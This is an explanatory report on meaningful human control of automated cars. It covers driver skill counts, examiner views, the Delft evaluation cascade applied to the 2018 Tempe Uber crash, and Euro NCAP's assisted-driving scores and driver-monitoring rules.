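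The reactor test can show that a candidate is able to handle a failure, but it provides little evidence of how alert he would be in the seventh hour of an uneventful night shift. During the test, he knows that something is about to go wrong and that an examiner is watching, so he is probably as alert as he will ever be at work. Better evidence would not remove this limitation.

### Counting what a driver has to do

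Drivers take no comparable test of supervision. A learner in Europe proves she can drive a car by hand, and her licence then allows her to supervise one that steers and brakes itself. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) counted the behaviours each job requires to estimate how much the two differ.

They used a distinction between three kinds of behaviour that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Skill-based behaviour happens without conscious attention, as when an experienced driver keeps the car in its lane while talking. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure, such as giving way at a certain kind of junction. Knowledge-based behaviour involves reasoning out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, such as when a driver's car slides on ice for the first time.

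Heikoop and colleagues counted 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 knowledge-based behaviours for a newly licensed driver driving without automation. The skills came from a list of what European candidates need to pass a driving test, from checking the oil to merging into traffic. The researchers found 151 main rules relevant to drivers in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and divided them into 254. No equivalent list of knowledge-based behaviours existed, so they collected 65 from descriptions of advanced driving courses, including defensive driving and skid handling.

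The effect of automation was harder to work out, because hardly any research existed. The researchers identified eight assistance systems already on sale and considered which behaviours each would take over. For example, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, takes over smooth braking behind that car. A lane-centring system takes over the rule about lane position. The systems also place new demands on the driver, who has to understand which tasks the car handles and when it is safe to attend to something else. For partial driving automation, the researchers identified 114 skills, 250 rules and 81 knowledge-based behaviours.

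With automation, the driver uses 14 fewer skills and 4 fewer rules, but has to deal with 16 more situations by reasoning. Heikoop and colleagues take this as evidence that automation changes the driver's job without simply making it easier, which fits Bainbridge's argument. The totals hide this shift because they barely differ, at 447 without automation and 445 with it.

But the counts give every behaviour equal weight. Checking the oil counts as much as steering smoothly, though a driver might check the oil a few times a year and steer all day. If the researchers had weighted each skill by how often drivers use it, the loss of 14 skills could have looked much larger than 11 percent. Weighting by danger might have made a single new demand, such as noticing that the car has stopped following its lane, outweigh a dozen others.

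The numbers also depend on how finely the researchers divided the list. They sometimes split a technique from an advanced course into smaller parts, such as separating skid control into understeer and oversteer. If they had split every technique into three, the 65 would have become 195 with no change in what drivers do. The skills, rules and knowledge-based behaviours also came from different kinds of document, so the numbers do not show that a driver relies on rules four times as much as on reasoning. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may matter more than others, and they suggest adding weights in later work. They also acknowledge that they had not tested their framework empirically.

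Rasmussen's distinction is also hard to apply to a list of tasks because it describes how a person does something, and the same task can move from one type to another. Changing gear is automatic for most experienced drivers, but it takes conscious effort for a learner and may do so again for someone who has not driven a manual car in ten years. Some items on the skills list are therefore probably not yet skill-based for the novice whom the researchers chose as their baseline. The researchers themselves warn that unused skills may deteriorate until the driver has to reason through them.

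An examiner should be especially careful with the figure of 114, because it covers only what the driver does while the automation is working. When the automation fails, she needs all 128 skills again, as well as the knowledge required to supervise it. By the researchers' count, a driver prepared for both jobs would need 128 skills, 254 rules and about 81 knowledge-based behaviours, or 463 in total. This total is no more precise than the other figures, but it correctly suggests that a licence for assisted driving should cover more than an ordinary one.

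The mismatch grows at level 3. Heikoop and colleagues estimate that, in the widest conditions a level 3 car might handle, the driver would regularly use only 43 skills but would still need the full set to take over when the car signalled. They conclude that it makes little sense to use such a person as the fallback, and that designers or control-room operators may be better able to satisfy the tracing condition. That conclusion rests more on the long-standing evidence about unused skills than on the skill counts, because counting behaviours cannot show whether anyone understands a system or accepts responsibility for it.

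### What driving examiners thought

In September 2018, eleven Dutch driving examiners met for about two hours to discuss assisted cars and meaningful human control. Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues (2020), in *A practitioner's View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners*, report that the examiners agreed that drivers often do not understand the assistance systems in their own cars. The examiners did not blame the drivers, because nobody between the manufacturer and the buyer has the job of explaining the systems. Their examples included a driver who brakes at the first beep of a parking sensor and one who leaves a motorway with adaptive cruise control still on. If the car has been moving slowly in heavy traffic, it may accelerate on the exit.

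The group was most persuasive about supervision, because it is part of their own work. An examiner sits beside a learner, watches the road and has to be ready to intervene. The group called this very demanding, said it requires extensive training, and doubted that everyone could learn to do it. They urged that drivers should not have to monitor an automated system at all. An unpredictable learner helps keep an examiner alert, whereas a driver whose car behaves perfectly for months has a duller and probably harder task.

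The group also recommended abolishing levels 3 and 4 because it believed they require monitoring. That objection applies instead to level 2, which requires constant monitoring. The examiners' experience is therefore strongest as evidence against the partial automation already on sale.

The examiners disagreed about training. Some thought that drivers could learn to anticipate an automated car's decisions step by step, while others doubted that anyone could learn much from a system whose reasoning is hidden, except through repeated exposure. Santoni de Sio and colleagues later pointed out that if drivers learn by experience, somebody still has to be responsible for the car while they are inexperienced. The examiners also disagreed about whether drivers who stop steering and braking would lose the ability to perform harder manoeuvres.

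The discussion involved eleven people on one evening, after the researchers gave an introduction to meaningful human control. Heikoop and colleagues worked from minutes and the lead author's memory, and they say the conclusions are their own interpretation and should not be attributed to the examiners. The discussion helps identify what a test might have to cover, but it cannot show how common any of these problems are.

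### Adding assisted driving to the test

Driving tests have been slow to change. The European Union's new driving licence directive, adopted in October 2025, adds driver assistance systems to what learners must know about, but member states have several years to apply it. Knowing about a system is also different from supervising one. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV notes that opinion is divided on whether formal tests should change. In *Driver training and testing in the era of automated driving*, van Driel, van den Beukel and colleagues found relatively few concrete research and policy activities.

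Many of the proposals for a practical test are Dutch. *Introducing ADAS Evaluation Into a Driving Exam*, from Delft University of Technology, presents a matrix that examiners could use to judge whether a candidate uses assistance systems safely. In *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*, Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) asked driving instructors for their views on training for these systems.

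For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) had eight experts who train new examiners for the Dutch licensing authority supervise a car themselves. Each sat in the back, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead, while a hidden professional driver imitated a level 3 system in real traffic jams. The participants thought aloud for about 73 minutes on average. They received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests in total, and took over another 43 times without a request, often because the car was leaving large gaps or holding up traffic.

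Although the participants knew that they could look away, most kept checking the mirrors and the road. From their comments, Bazilinskyy and colleagues derive four things for an examiner to assess. The candidate should:

- check all around the car after a takeover request, before steering or braking;
- work out why the car made the request, or at least look for the reason;
- take over voluntarily when the car is disrupting traffic;
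- confirm whether the car or the driver is now in control, and operate the controls reliably.

An examiner could observe most of this without special equipment. The second item needs care because the experimenters were allowed to issue requests at random, so when participants complained that they couldn't see a reason for a request, there may have been none. In a real test, too, a car might issue a request because of a sensor fault that nobody inside can identify, and it would be unfair to penalise a candidate for failing to explain it.

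The experts' constant vigilance is also a doubtful guide to ordinary driving. They watch traffic for a living, and thinking aloud gave them a reason to keep watching. One attributed his alertness to professional habit. Bazilinskyy and colleagues accept this but argue that expert behaviour is still the right standard for a licence, since examiners already hold learners to a higher standard than most people keep up afterwards. They have not yet proposed a pass mark or a way of combining the four items. Adding up the scores would be a poor choice, because a candidate who checks her mirrors perfectly but does not realise that she is now driving should presumably fail.

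A Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes, so it can include at most a few short periods of automated driving. Nearly anyone can pay attention for that long, particularly with an examiner in the next seat. Bazilinskyy and colleagues therefore suggest covering sustained supervision mainly in driver training, where an instructor could let a learner experience a long, uneventful drive and see how well she stays attentive.

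## The Delft evaluation cascade, with a fatal crash as an example

A designer or manager who never sits in the car can also satisfy the tracing condition, so an evaluator has to score several people, not just the driver, and combine their scores. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, proposed a way to do this. They divided an automated car and its driver into components, so that an evaluator could follow the chain of control from people to the vehicle. Their scoring method, the evaluation cascade, came out of a joint project by engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology from 2017 to 2021.

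### Four aspects and a rule for combining them

The evaluator scores each person on four aspects:

- A, operational control: how far they operate the vehicle;
- B, involvement: how far they take part in the system at all;
- C, understanding: how well they can understand and use the system;
- D, responsibility: how well they understand their own moral responsibility for it.

Aspects C and D are the two parts of tracing. The researchers put A and B first because, in their view, control requires something to operate the vehicle, and human control requires a human to take part. The scale has six points, presumably 0 to 5, since the published scores are out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the scoring as subjective and present the table as a compressed version for policymakers and engineers to expand.

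For each aspect, the evaluator takes the highest score that anyone achieved. For A, this is also the critical score. For B, C and D, the critical score is the lower of the aspect's best score and the critical score of the aspect before it. The critical score for D is the final result. If M is the best score for an aspect and K is its critical score, the rule is:

K(A) = M(A)

K(B) = min(M(B), K(A))

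K(C) = min(M(C), K(B))

K(D) = min(M(D), K(C))

Substituting each line into the next gives K(D) = min(M(A), M(B), M(C), M(D)), so the result is the lowest of the four best scores, whatever the order of the aspects. The order affects only the intermediate critical scores, which show where control first becomes weak.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues take the best score on each aspect because one person who performs it perfectly may guarantee control, so the others' performance matters less. If the driver steers well, for example, the engineer doesn't need to be able to steer. They carry the lower score forward because each aspect depends on the ones before it. The evaluator first identifies who exerts control, then asks what those people know and can do, and then whether they understand that their actions have moral consequences. This reasoning assumes that the same people are assessed on every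 aspect, but the formula uses the best score on each aspect regardless of who earned it.

The published example is a car that a person can drive by hand or leave to the automation. It scored 5 for operational control, 4 for involvement, 2 for understanding and 2 for responsibility, so the result was 2 out of 5, whereas the average would have been 3.25. The researchers found it relatively easy to establish who was operating the car, and took the two low scores as a sign of how much designers still have to do.

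The 2 for responsibility is hard to interpret. If it is a critical score, the best score for responsibility could have been anything from 2 to 5, because the 2 for understanding limits the critical score to 2. If the manufacturer trained its drivers until understanding reached 5, the result would rise to 4 had the best score for responsibility already been 4 or 5, but it would stay at 2 had that score been 2. An evaluator should therefore publish everyone's scores alongside the critical ones.

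It is also somewhat unclear whether the rule covers only people. Santoni de Sio and colleagues state it for human agents, but they describe the 5 and the 4 as scores for the car's automated driving control system. If only people count, the best score for operational control in a driverless car might be 0, and the result would then be 0 no matter how well anyone understood the car. That would contradict the theory, under which meaningful human control is possible without a human at the wheel. Counting the automated system for aspect A avoids this, but the evaluator then learns very little from that aspect, since something is nearly always operating a moving car.

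### Understanding in one person, responsibility in another

Suppose a delivery company buys vans that steer themselves on main roads but sometimes lose their lane in heavy rain. The engineer who designed the steering knows about the rain but regards accidents as the company's business. The company's manager accepts that she would be to blame for an accident but has never heard about the rain. The driver hasn't either, though he keeps his hands near the wheel and takes his duty to other people seriously. An evaluator might score them like this:

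| | A: operational control | B: involvement | C: understanding | D: responsibility | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Engineer | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Manager | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Best score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| Critical score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |

The vans score a perfect 5, even though the only person who knows about the rain feels no duty to act on it and the two people who would act don't know about it. Tracing failed in the chemical plant for the same reason.

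Tracing requires one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The lower of the two scores is 1 for both the driver and the engineer and 2 for the manager, so nobody scores above 2 on both.

An evaluator could be stricter and ask how well the best single person does on all four aspects. That person is the driver, whose lowest score is 1. This figure can never exceed the cascade's result. Nobody's score on an aspect can be higher than the best score for that aspect, so nobody's lowest score can be higher than the lowest of the best scores. If s(p, k) is person p's score on aspect k, then:

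max over p of (min over k of s(p, k)) ≤ min over k of (max over p of s(p, k))

The two sides are equal only if someone scores at least as high as the cascade's result on every aspect. Otherwise the gap can be as large as the whole scale. If one colleague scores 5, 5, 5 and 0 and another scores 0, 0, 0 and 5, the cascade's result is 5, but each colleague's lowest score is 0.

Asking one person to do well on all four aspects would be too strict, because tracing does not require the person who understands the car to be driving it. A better correction would leave A and B as they are and replace C and D with a joint score. To calculate it, the evaluator would take the lower of each person's C and D scores, then use the highest of those results. The vans would get min(5, 5, 2) = 2.

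Organisations divide knowledge among their members all the time, but that doesn't justify the original rule. If the engineer tells the manager about the rain, her own score for understanding goes up, perhaps to 4, and the joint score goes up with it. If he doesn't, dividing the knowledge was a mistake, and the joint score should reflect that.

The original rule also makes it easy to improve a result on paper, because adding a person to the table can never lower it. A company whose weak point is responsibility could raise its result by appointing an ethics officer who scores 5 for that aspect, even if he has no influence over the software.

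A low result is more trustworthy than a high one. No single person can do better than the cascade's result on all four aspects, and the joint score can't raise it either, so the published 2 out of 5 still indicates weak human control if the individual scores were right. After a high result, an evaluator still has to check whether any one person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility.

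### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The main official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

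The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It was 9:58 pm, but the road was dry and the street lights were on. According to the NTSB, the system was driving, and the operator in the driver's seat had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. Mackworth's observers had lost little accuracy after that long, so the vigilance decrement alone would not explain much. Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device and didn't see Herzberg in time.

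The car's sensors had detected Herzberg much earlier. The timings below come from summaries of the investigation in the trade publication Smart Cities Dive and in *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg. It then changed its classification of her several times, and each time it began tracking her afresh. |
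| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane. The system planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. |
| Just under 1.5 | The system identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency, with the car moving at 40 miles per hour. |
| 0.2 | The system alerted the operator that the car was slowing down. The operator then took the wheel. |

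Because the system kept starting again, it could not determine that Herzberg was moving into the car's path. KPBS (2019) reported the NTSB's findings that the system did not recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian, and that Uber had not designed its braking system to avoid an imminent collision. *Blind Spot* adds that Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. The Volvo's own emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's system was driving, which left the operator as the only safeguard in an emergency.

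To stop the car in time, an attentive operator would have had to recognise the danger at least 2.8 seconds before impact. This assumes that the operator needed 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 40 miles per hour, or about 18 metres per second, the car would have travelled 27 metres before the brakes came on and another 23 while stopping. Without braking, it covered those 50 metres in 2.8 seconds. The sensors detected Herzberg twice as early, though in the dark a person might have seen her later than they did. An operator who recognised the danger too late to stop might still have reduced the force of the collision by braking. By the time of the alert, the car was less than 4 metres away and nobody could have reacted.

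Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Fortune reported that the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The unit that ran the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

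### An illustrative score for Tempe

The scores below illustrate how the cascade applies to these facts. The Delft group did not assign them, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different numbers.

| | A: operational control | B: involvement | C: understanding | D: responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 5 | – | – | – |
| Operator | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Software engineers | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
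| Uber's managers | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Best score | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Critical score | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The operator gets 1 for involvement because of the video, and 2 for understanding because relying on the car so heavily suggests a poor grasp of what it could do. The engineers get 4 for understanding because they knew that the emergency functions were unreliable and that the car depended on an operator. They lose a point because their software handled someone crossing outside a crosswalk so badly. The managers score low because of the missing safety plan and the removal of the second operator.

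The result is 3 out of 5, which seems high given how much had gone wrong. The joint version gives 2, because nobody in the table scores above 2 for both understanding and responsibility. If only people count towards operational control, the result drops to 1.

The operator's inattention doesn't affect any of these results. If the operator had been watching the road and scored 5 for involvement, the best scores would be 5, 5, 4 and 3, and the result would still be 3. The joint version would still give 2, and the version that counts only people would still give 1, because the car was driving either way. The cascade assesses an arrangement of people and machines, so an operator's state at a particular moment may not change the result. An investigator who wants to know why Herzberg died would have to consider the operator's inattention as well.

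The scores for responsibility are the least certain. The record of a crash shows what people did, but it is much weaker evidence of what they believed they would have to answer for. An evaluator could ask them, but after a death they have legal reasons to be careful about what they admit. Interviews before a system goes on the road would provide better evidence. Scoring engineers and managers individually would also help, since one engineer may understand the software while another feels responsible for it.

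### How the Delft group judged crashes and truck platoons

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examined the Tempe crash and two Tesla crashes. In Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit a truck's trailer, and the Tesla's driver died. In California in May 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. The researchers treated all three vehicles as partially automated and judged tracking and tracing in words, without using the cascade's scores.

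They judged that tracking failed in all three cases, because people have moral, social and legal reasons to want a car to brake or swerve before it hits someone or something, and none of these cars did so suitably. For Tempe, they used the NTSB's preliminary report, according to which the system detected Herzberg 6 seconds before impact and determined at 1.3 seconds that it needed to brake. They interpreted this as the system treating her as an anomaly and ignoring her. Later findings showed that the software's behavior was more complicated, but the judgment that tracking failed still holds, since the car did not respond to a reason that everyone shared.

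For tracing, Calvert and colleagues considered drivers and designers separately. They thought a driver should be able to appreciate the moral consequences of failing to supervise the car. But they doubted that drivers could properly appreciate what the car could do or how well they themselves could react, given the evidence that people are poor at monitoring. The designers understood the system's limits, since the manufacturers had stated them clearly. However, many companies used disclaimers to shield themselves from blame, and the researchers concluded that designers only partly recognized their own moral responsibility. Nobody satisfied both parts of tracing, so there was a gap in control.

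This argument depends on looking for both understanding and responsibility in the same person. If an evaluator turned the verdicts into scores, the drivers would score low on understanding and high on responsibility, and the designers the reverse. Taking the best score for each aspect separately would therefore give a high score on both. If operational control and involvement also scored well, the cascade would rate the system highly in the situation that Calvert and colleagues describe as a gap. The verbal analysis is closer to the theory, and to agree with it, the cascade needs to score the two aspects jointly for each person.

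Parts of the verbal analysis are weaker. The researchers list the state of both Tesla drivers as unknown, and they infer that the drivers could not monitor well enough partly from their failure to avoid the crashes, though a capable driver can also fail once. The disclaimers are good evidence of a company's legal strategy but weak evidence of whether an engineer feels responsible. Three serious crashes are also a poor basis for the paper's broader conclusion about cars at levels 1 to 3, though the research on monitoring gives that conclusion some independent support. Calvert and colleagues note that an accident does not necessarily mean a loss of control, and that a human driver might not have prevented these crashes either.

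In a truck platoon, trucks follow one another closely and exchange information by radio, so each can respond almost at once when the truck ahead changes speed. Driving close together reduces air resistance and saves fuel. In *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) analysed the control each person has over a platoon. They then considered two hypothetical cases at the level of the whole system and analysed the driver's role separately. The driver of the leading truck directly influences how the trucks behind move. The drivers behind have little or no operational control while the platoon is running, but they still have to monitor their own trucks and be ready to take over.

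Suppose two trucks are travelling at 80 kilometres per hour with a gap of half a second, or 11 metres. The leading truck brakes hard just as the radio link fails. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, his truck covers 33 metres before he brakes. With equally good brakes, he would need a gap of at least 33 metres to avoid a collision. He can't stop in time, even if the company has named him as the person responsible for his truck.

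Calvert and colleagues conclude that designers have made progress, but problems remain with the conditions in which platoons can operate and with what the drivers have to do. They also argue that naming someone responsible does not satisfy important ethical and societal standards. The cascade could miss this problem too, because the leading driver might score 5 for operational control over both trucks, and this would count as the best score for the second truck even though its own driver could do nothing.

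### Blame for crashes that drivers could not avoid

Santoni de Sio and colleagues discuss what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for something they could not control. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether members of the public would blame drivers in this way. They asked participants to attribute responsibility for a crash to the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash.

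TU Delft's *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* gives the researchers' view that responsibility should match the driver's ability to control the car. If using the automation reduces that ability, some of the responsibility should move to the automation or its manufacturer. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* (2022) calls a mismatch between responsibility and ability to control the car a culpability gap. The term can be confusing because it usually suggests that there is nobody to blame, whereas the participants here readily blamed someone, though perhaps the wrong person.

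The study shows how people assign blame, which doesn't establish who deserves it. A participant might also have blamed the driver for using automation that he knew would slow his reactions. That view is coherent, but it is harder to defend when the manufacturer has encouraged the driver to trust the car.

Beckers and colleagues recommend raising public awareness of the difficulties that automation causes for drivers. Better information might help people decide when to use these systems, but it may do little to change how they assign blame, since the participants already recognised the loss of ability and still blamed the driver.

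The finding gives evaluators a reason to be wary of high scores for responsibility. A driver who expects everyone to blame him after a crash may well score 5 for aspect D. The manufacturer could raise that score further by adding a dashboard warning, without making him better at supervising the car. Only a separate check of his understanding and ability would show that he was in a moral crumple zone.

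### Calvert's nine principles

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to bring together the different ways in which researchers had applied the concept. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, and compared meaningful human control with related ideas such as certification and contestable AI, the view that people should be able to challenge an AI system's decisions. From this he derived nine principles:

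- Distinguish people close to the machine's operation, such as a driver, from people further away, such as designers and regulators.
- Satisfy the tracing condition.
- Satisfy the tracking condition.
- Consider the whole system, including how its parts interact.
- Use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them.
- Keep improving the system, through deliberate changes by designers or regulators and through what users and machines learn from experience.
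- Involve a broad range of stakeholders in design and evaluation.
- Make the roles of the human and the machine clear.
- Build in redundancy, so that one failure does not lead to a catastrophe.

The principles draw attention to facts about the Tempe crash that the four aspects leave out. Uber made the kind of deliberate change that Calvert has in mind when it revised its software, but only after Herzberg's death. An evaluator applying the principle about the whole system would have asked what could still stop the car once Uber had disabled two kinds of emergency braking.

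The principles contain no scores or pass marks. Calvert suggests that evaluators assess people's ability and knowledge, which could include formal or informal certification, such as a licence. He also describes the cascade as a quantitative evaluation that produces a tangible score for the presence of meaningful human control. That claims too much, because the score covers only tracing, and a system could score 5 while failing to respond to anyone's reasons. Santoni de Sio and colleagues class the cascade as a qualitative method, which seems more accurate because the numbers represent an evaluator's judgements.

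Calvert's version of tracing requires "one or more human agents" with the necessary knowledge, ability and moral understanding. A company could read this as letting several people meet the requirement between them, so the wording does not solve the problem of scores spread across different people.

Redundancy is the principle that adds most to the cascade. Calvert acknowledges that it was not previously part of the theory of meaningful human control. The cascade does not measure redundancy, because adding a second person who is as good as the first leaves the best score unchanged. The result would therefore have stayed the same when Uber removed one of two equally able operators from each car. Yet if each operator had independently looked away 10% of the time, both would have been looking away at once only 1% of the time. In practice, the benefit would probably have been smaller, because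 each might have relied on the other to watch. An evaluator could show the loss of the second operator by reporting the second-best score for each aspect next to the best one.

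## Safety ratings and driver-monitoring rules for assisted cars

Most drivers of assisted cars supervise the system without a second operator, so carmakers use steering-wheel sensors and cameras to check on them. Safety organisations now rate these safeguards, and regulators have begun to require some of them. These schemes test the car's means of keeping the driver attentive, rather than testing the driver as a licensing examiner does.

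### How Euro NCAP grades an assisted car

Euro NCAP, a body backed by several European governments and by motoring, consumer and insurance organisations, publishes star ratings for new cars. In 2020 it also began grading partial driving automation on motorways. Under its *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems* (2020), a car can earn up to 100 points in each of three areas.

Driver Engagement has four parts, worth 25 points each. Consumer information covers the system's name, advertising, quick start guide and handbook. System status covers the displays and sounds that tell the driver what the car is doing. Driver monitoring covers the checks on the driver's hands, and on their eyes if the car has a suitable camera. Driving collaboration covers what happens when the driver steers while the automation is on. A tester drives at 72 kilometres per hour and turns the wheel slightly one way and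 then the other, as if avoiding a pothole. The system gets full marks for its response if it keeps assisting and then recentres the car, and none if the driver has to switch it on again.

Vehicle Assistance measures how well the car drives. Testers send it towards stationary and slower cars at up to 130 kilometres per hour, and through an S-shaped bend at up to 120. Safety Backup measures how the car responds when something goes wrong. For example, testers cover a sensor to see whether the system shuts down, or take their hands off the wheel and ignore every warning.

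Euro NCAP combines the three scores like this:

Assistance Competence = min(Driver Engagement, Vehicle Assistance)

Total = Assistance Competence + Safety Backup

The total is out of 200. A car needs 100 points for a grade of Entry, 120 for Moderate, 140 for Good and 160 for Very Good.

Weak engagement therefore limits the credit for strong assistance, much as a low critical score does in the Delft cascade. A car that offers more assistance must do more to keep its driver engaged, a principle that echoes Bainbridge. But Euro NCAP applies the lowest-score rule to only two of the three areas and then adds the third, Safety Backup, to the total, so good emergency braking can make up for poor engagement.

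### The Tesla Model 3 in 2020

Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model 3 Autopilot* (2020) gives these scores:

| Area | Part | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver Engagement | Consumer information | 10.0 | 25 |
| | System status | 16.5 | 25 |
| | Driver monitoring | 10.0 | 25 |
| | Driving collaboration | 0.0 | 25 |
| Vehicle Assistance | Speed assistance | 16.7 | 25 |
| | Adaptive cruise control | 40.0 | 40 |
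| | Steering assistance | 35.0 | 35 |
| Safety Backup | System failure | 25.0 | 25 |
| | Unresponsive driver | 20.0 | 25 |
| | Collision avoidance | 50.0 | 50 |

The parts add up to 36.5 for Driver Engagement, 91.7 for Vehicle Assistance and 95 for Safety Backup. Most of the component scores follow directly from the rules. A name containing "auto" or "pilot" gets 0 out of 10, and "Autopilot" contains both. Euro NCAP also judged that Tesla's promotional material suggested full automation, so the car lost the 5 points for marketing. The 10 points for consumer information must therefore be for the quick start guide and the handbook. The car had an internal camera but didn't use it to monitor the driver, so it received only the 10 monitoring points for meeting the legal minimum. It got nothing for collaboration because it resisted the driver's steering and then switched itself off.

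The Safety Backup score is better than it looks because Euro NCAP reserved the 5 missing points for a more advanced response to an incapacitated driver, such as stopping on the hard shoulder. Euro NCAP noted that regulations restricted such manoeuvres at the time.

Assistance Competence is the lower of 36.5 and 91.7, so the total is 36.5 + 95 = 131.5, and the grade is Moderate. NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Scores Low for Driver Engagement in European Safety Rating* gives the published total as 131, which presumably reflects rounding down. Other rules would have given quite different results:

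| Rule | Result | Grade at the same percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP's rule | 131.5 of 200 (66%) | Moderate |
| Plain sum of all three areas | 223.2 of 300 (74%) | Good |
| Vehicle Assistance plus Safety Backup | 186.7 of 200 (93%) | Very Good |
| Lowest of the three areas | 36.5 of 100 (37%) | None |

The cap lowered the car's rating by one grade compared with a plain sum, and by two compared with a rating that ignored the driver. It also meant that better steering or cruise control could not have raised the total. But if Tesla had put "assist" in the name and dropped "auto" and "pilot", Driver Engagement would have risen to 46.5 and the total to 141.5, which is a Good. A misleading name may well encourage a driver to trust the car too much, but it seems odd that a car could gain a grade without getting any better at detecting that its driver has stopped watching.

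The cap can also hide good engagement. Euro NCAP (2020) gave the Renault Clio and Peugeot 2008 only an Entry grade because their assistance was relatively modest, but observed that this modesty kept the driver from disengaging. The Tesla's higher grade could easily have misled a buyer who wanted to know which car would keep her attentive, and the engagement scores would have been a better guide.

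The same weakness appeared in 2025. In Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), the Tesla Model S scored 30 percent for Assistance Competence and 94 percent for Safety Backup, while the Volvo EX30 scored 62 and 72 percent. Their totals were 124 and 134, so both were rated Moderate, although the Volvo's competence score was about twice the Tesla's. A minimum of 50 percent for Assistance Competence would have failed only the Tesla among the nine cars in that round.

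### A minimum score for monitoring

Euro NCAP has since set minimum scores for assisted driving, but they affect the main star rating rather than the assisted-driving grade, which still uses the 2020 formula. The rules first appeared in March 2025 in Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* and apply to cars tested from January 2026. A car that offers assisted driving must now get at least 50 percent for driver monitoring and at least 50 percent for driving collaboration. If it misses either, it gets no driver-monitoring points in the star rating. Losing those points could matter a good deal to a manufacturer, because The Brake Report's *Euro NCAP Unveils Major 2026 Safety Testing Protocols* explains that the star rating now has its own minimum thresholds for each of four stages of safety.

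The points for monitoring have also changed. In 2020, a car could get 10 of the 25 points by complying with UN Regulation 79, an older rule on steering systems. That rule allows the driver's hands to be off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one, and the system then has another 30 seconds to switch off. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers more than 2 kilometres in that minute. The rule also doesn't require the car to monitor the driver's eyes, so a driver could read a message with one hand on the wheel without triggering a warning.

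Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems* (2024) gave 5 points to systems that complied with Regulation 79 and also locked the driver out for the rest of the journey after at most three severe hands-off warnings. It gave another 5 to systems that sensed the driver's hands directly instead of relying on the force they apply to the wheel. Euro NCAP judged the Volvo EX30's approach to keeping hands on the wheel unsafe, and one of its main complaints was that the car had no lock-out.

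Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems* (2026), revised in July, is the current edition. It gives no points for legal compliance and only 5 for sensing hands. The other 20 are for dealing with distraction: 6 for a single long look away, 6 for repeated short ones and 8 for phone use. The car must detect drivers who turn their heads and, for full marks, those who move only their eyes. It earns points for warning the driver, and more for changing how the assistance behaves if the manufacturer can show that the change makes driving safer.

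A lock-out after three distractions earns 4 bonus points, though the distraction score cannot exceed 20. The 2025 edition allowed systems to count distractions over at most 15 minutes, and Euro NCAP has extended this limit to 30 minutes. A manufacturer can therefore earn the bonus with a system that locks out drivers whose distractions are further apart.

A car could reach the monitoring floor of 12.5 points, half of those available, without detecting phone use or doing anything beyond warning the driver. It would get 5 points for sensing hands, 3 for warnings about two kinds of long distraction and 4.5 for warnings about three kinds of short distraction. The collaboration floor is much stricter in practice. The response to the driver's steering is worth 20 points, which the car now gets only if it meets every condition, and the force needed to steer is worth 5. A car that fails on the response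 can therefore get at most 5 of the 12.5 points it needs.

The 2020 Model 3 would have fallen below both minimum scores because it monitored the driver only by measuring force on the steering wheel, which no longer earns points, and it scored zero for collaboration.

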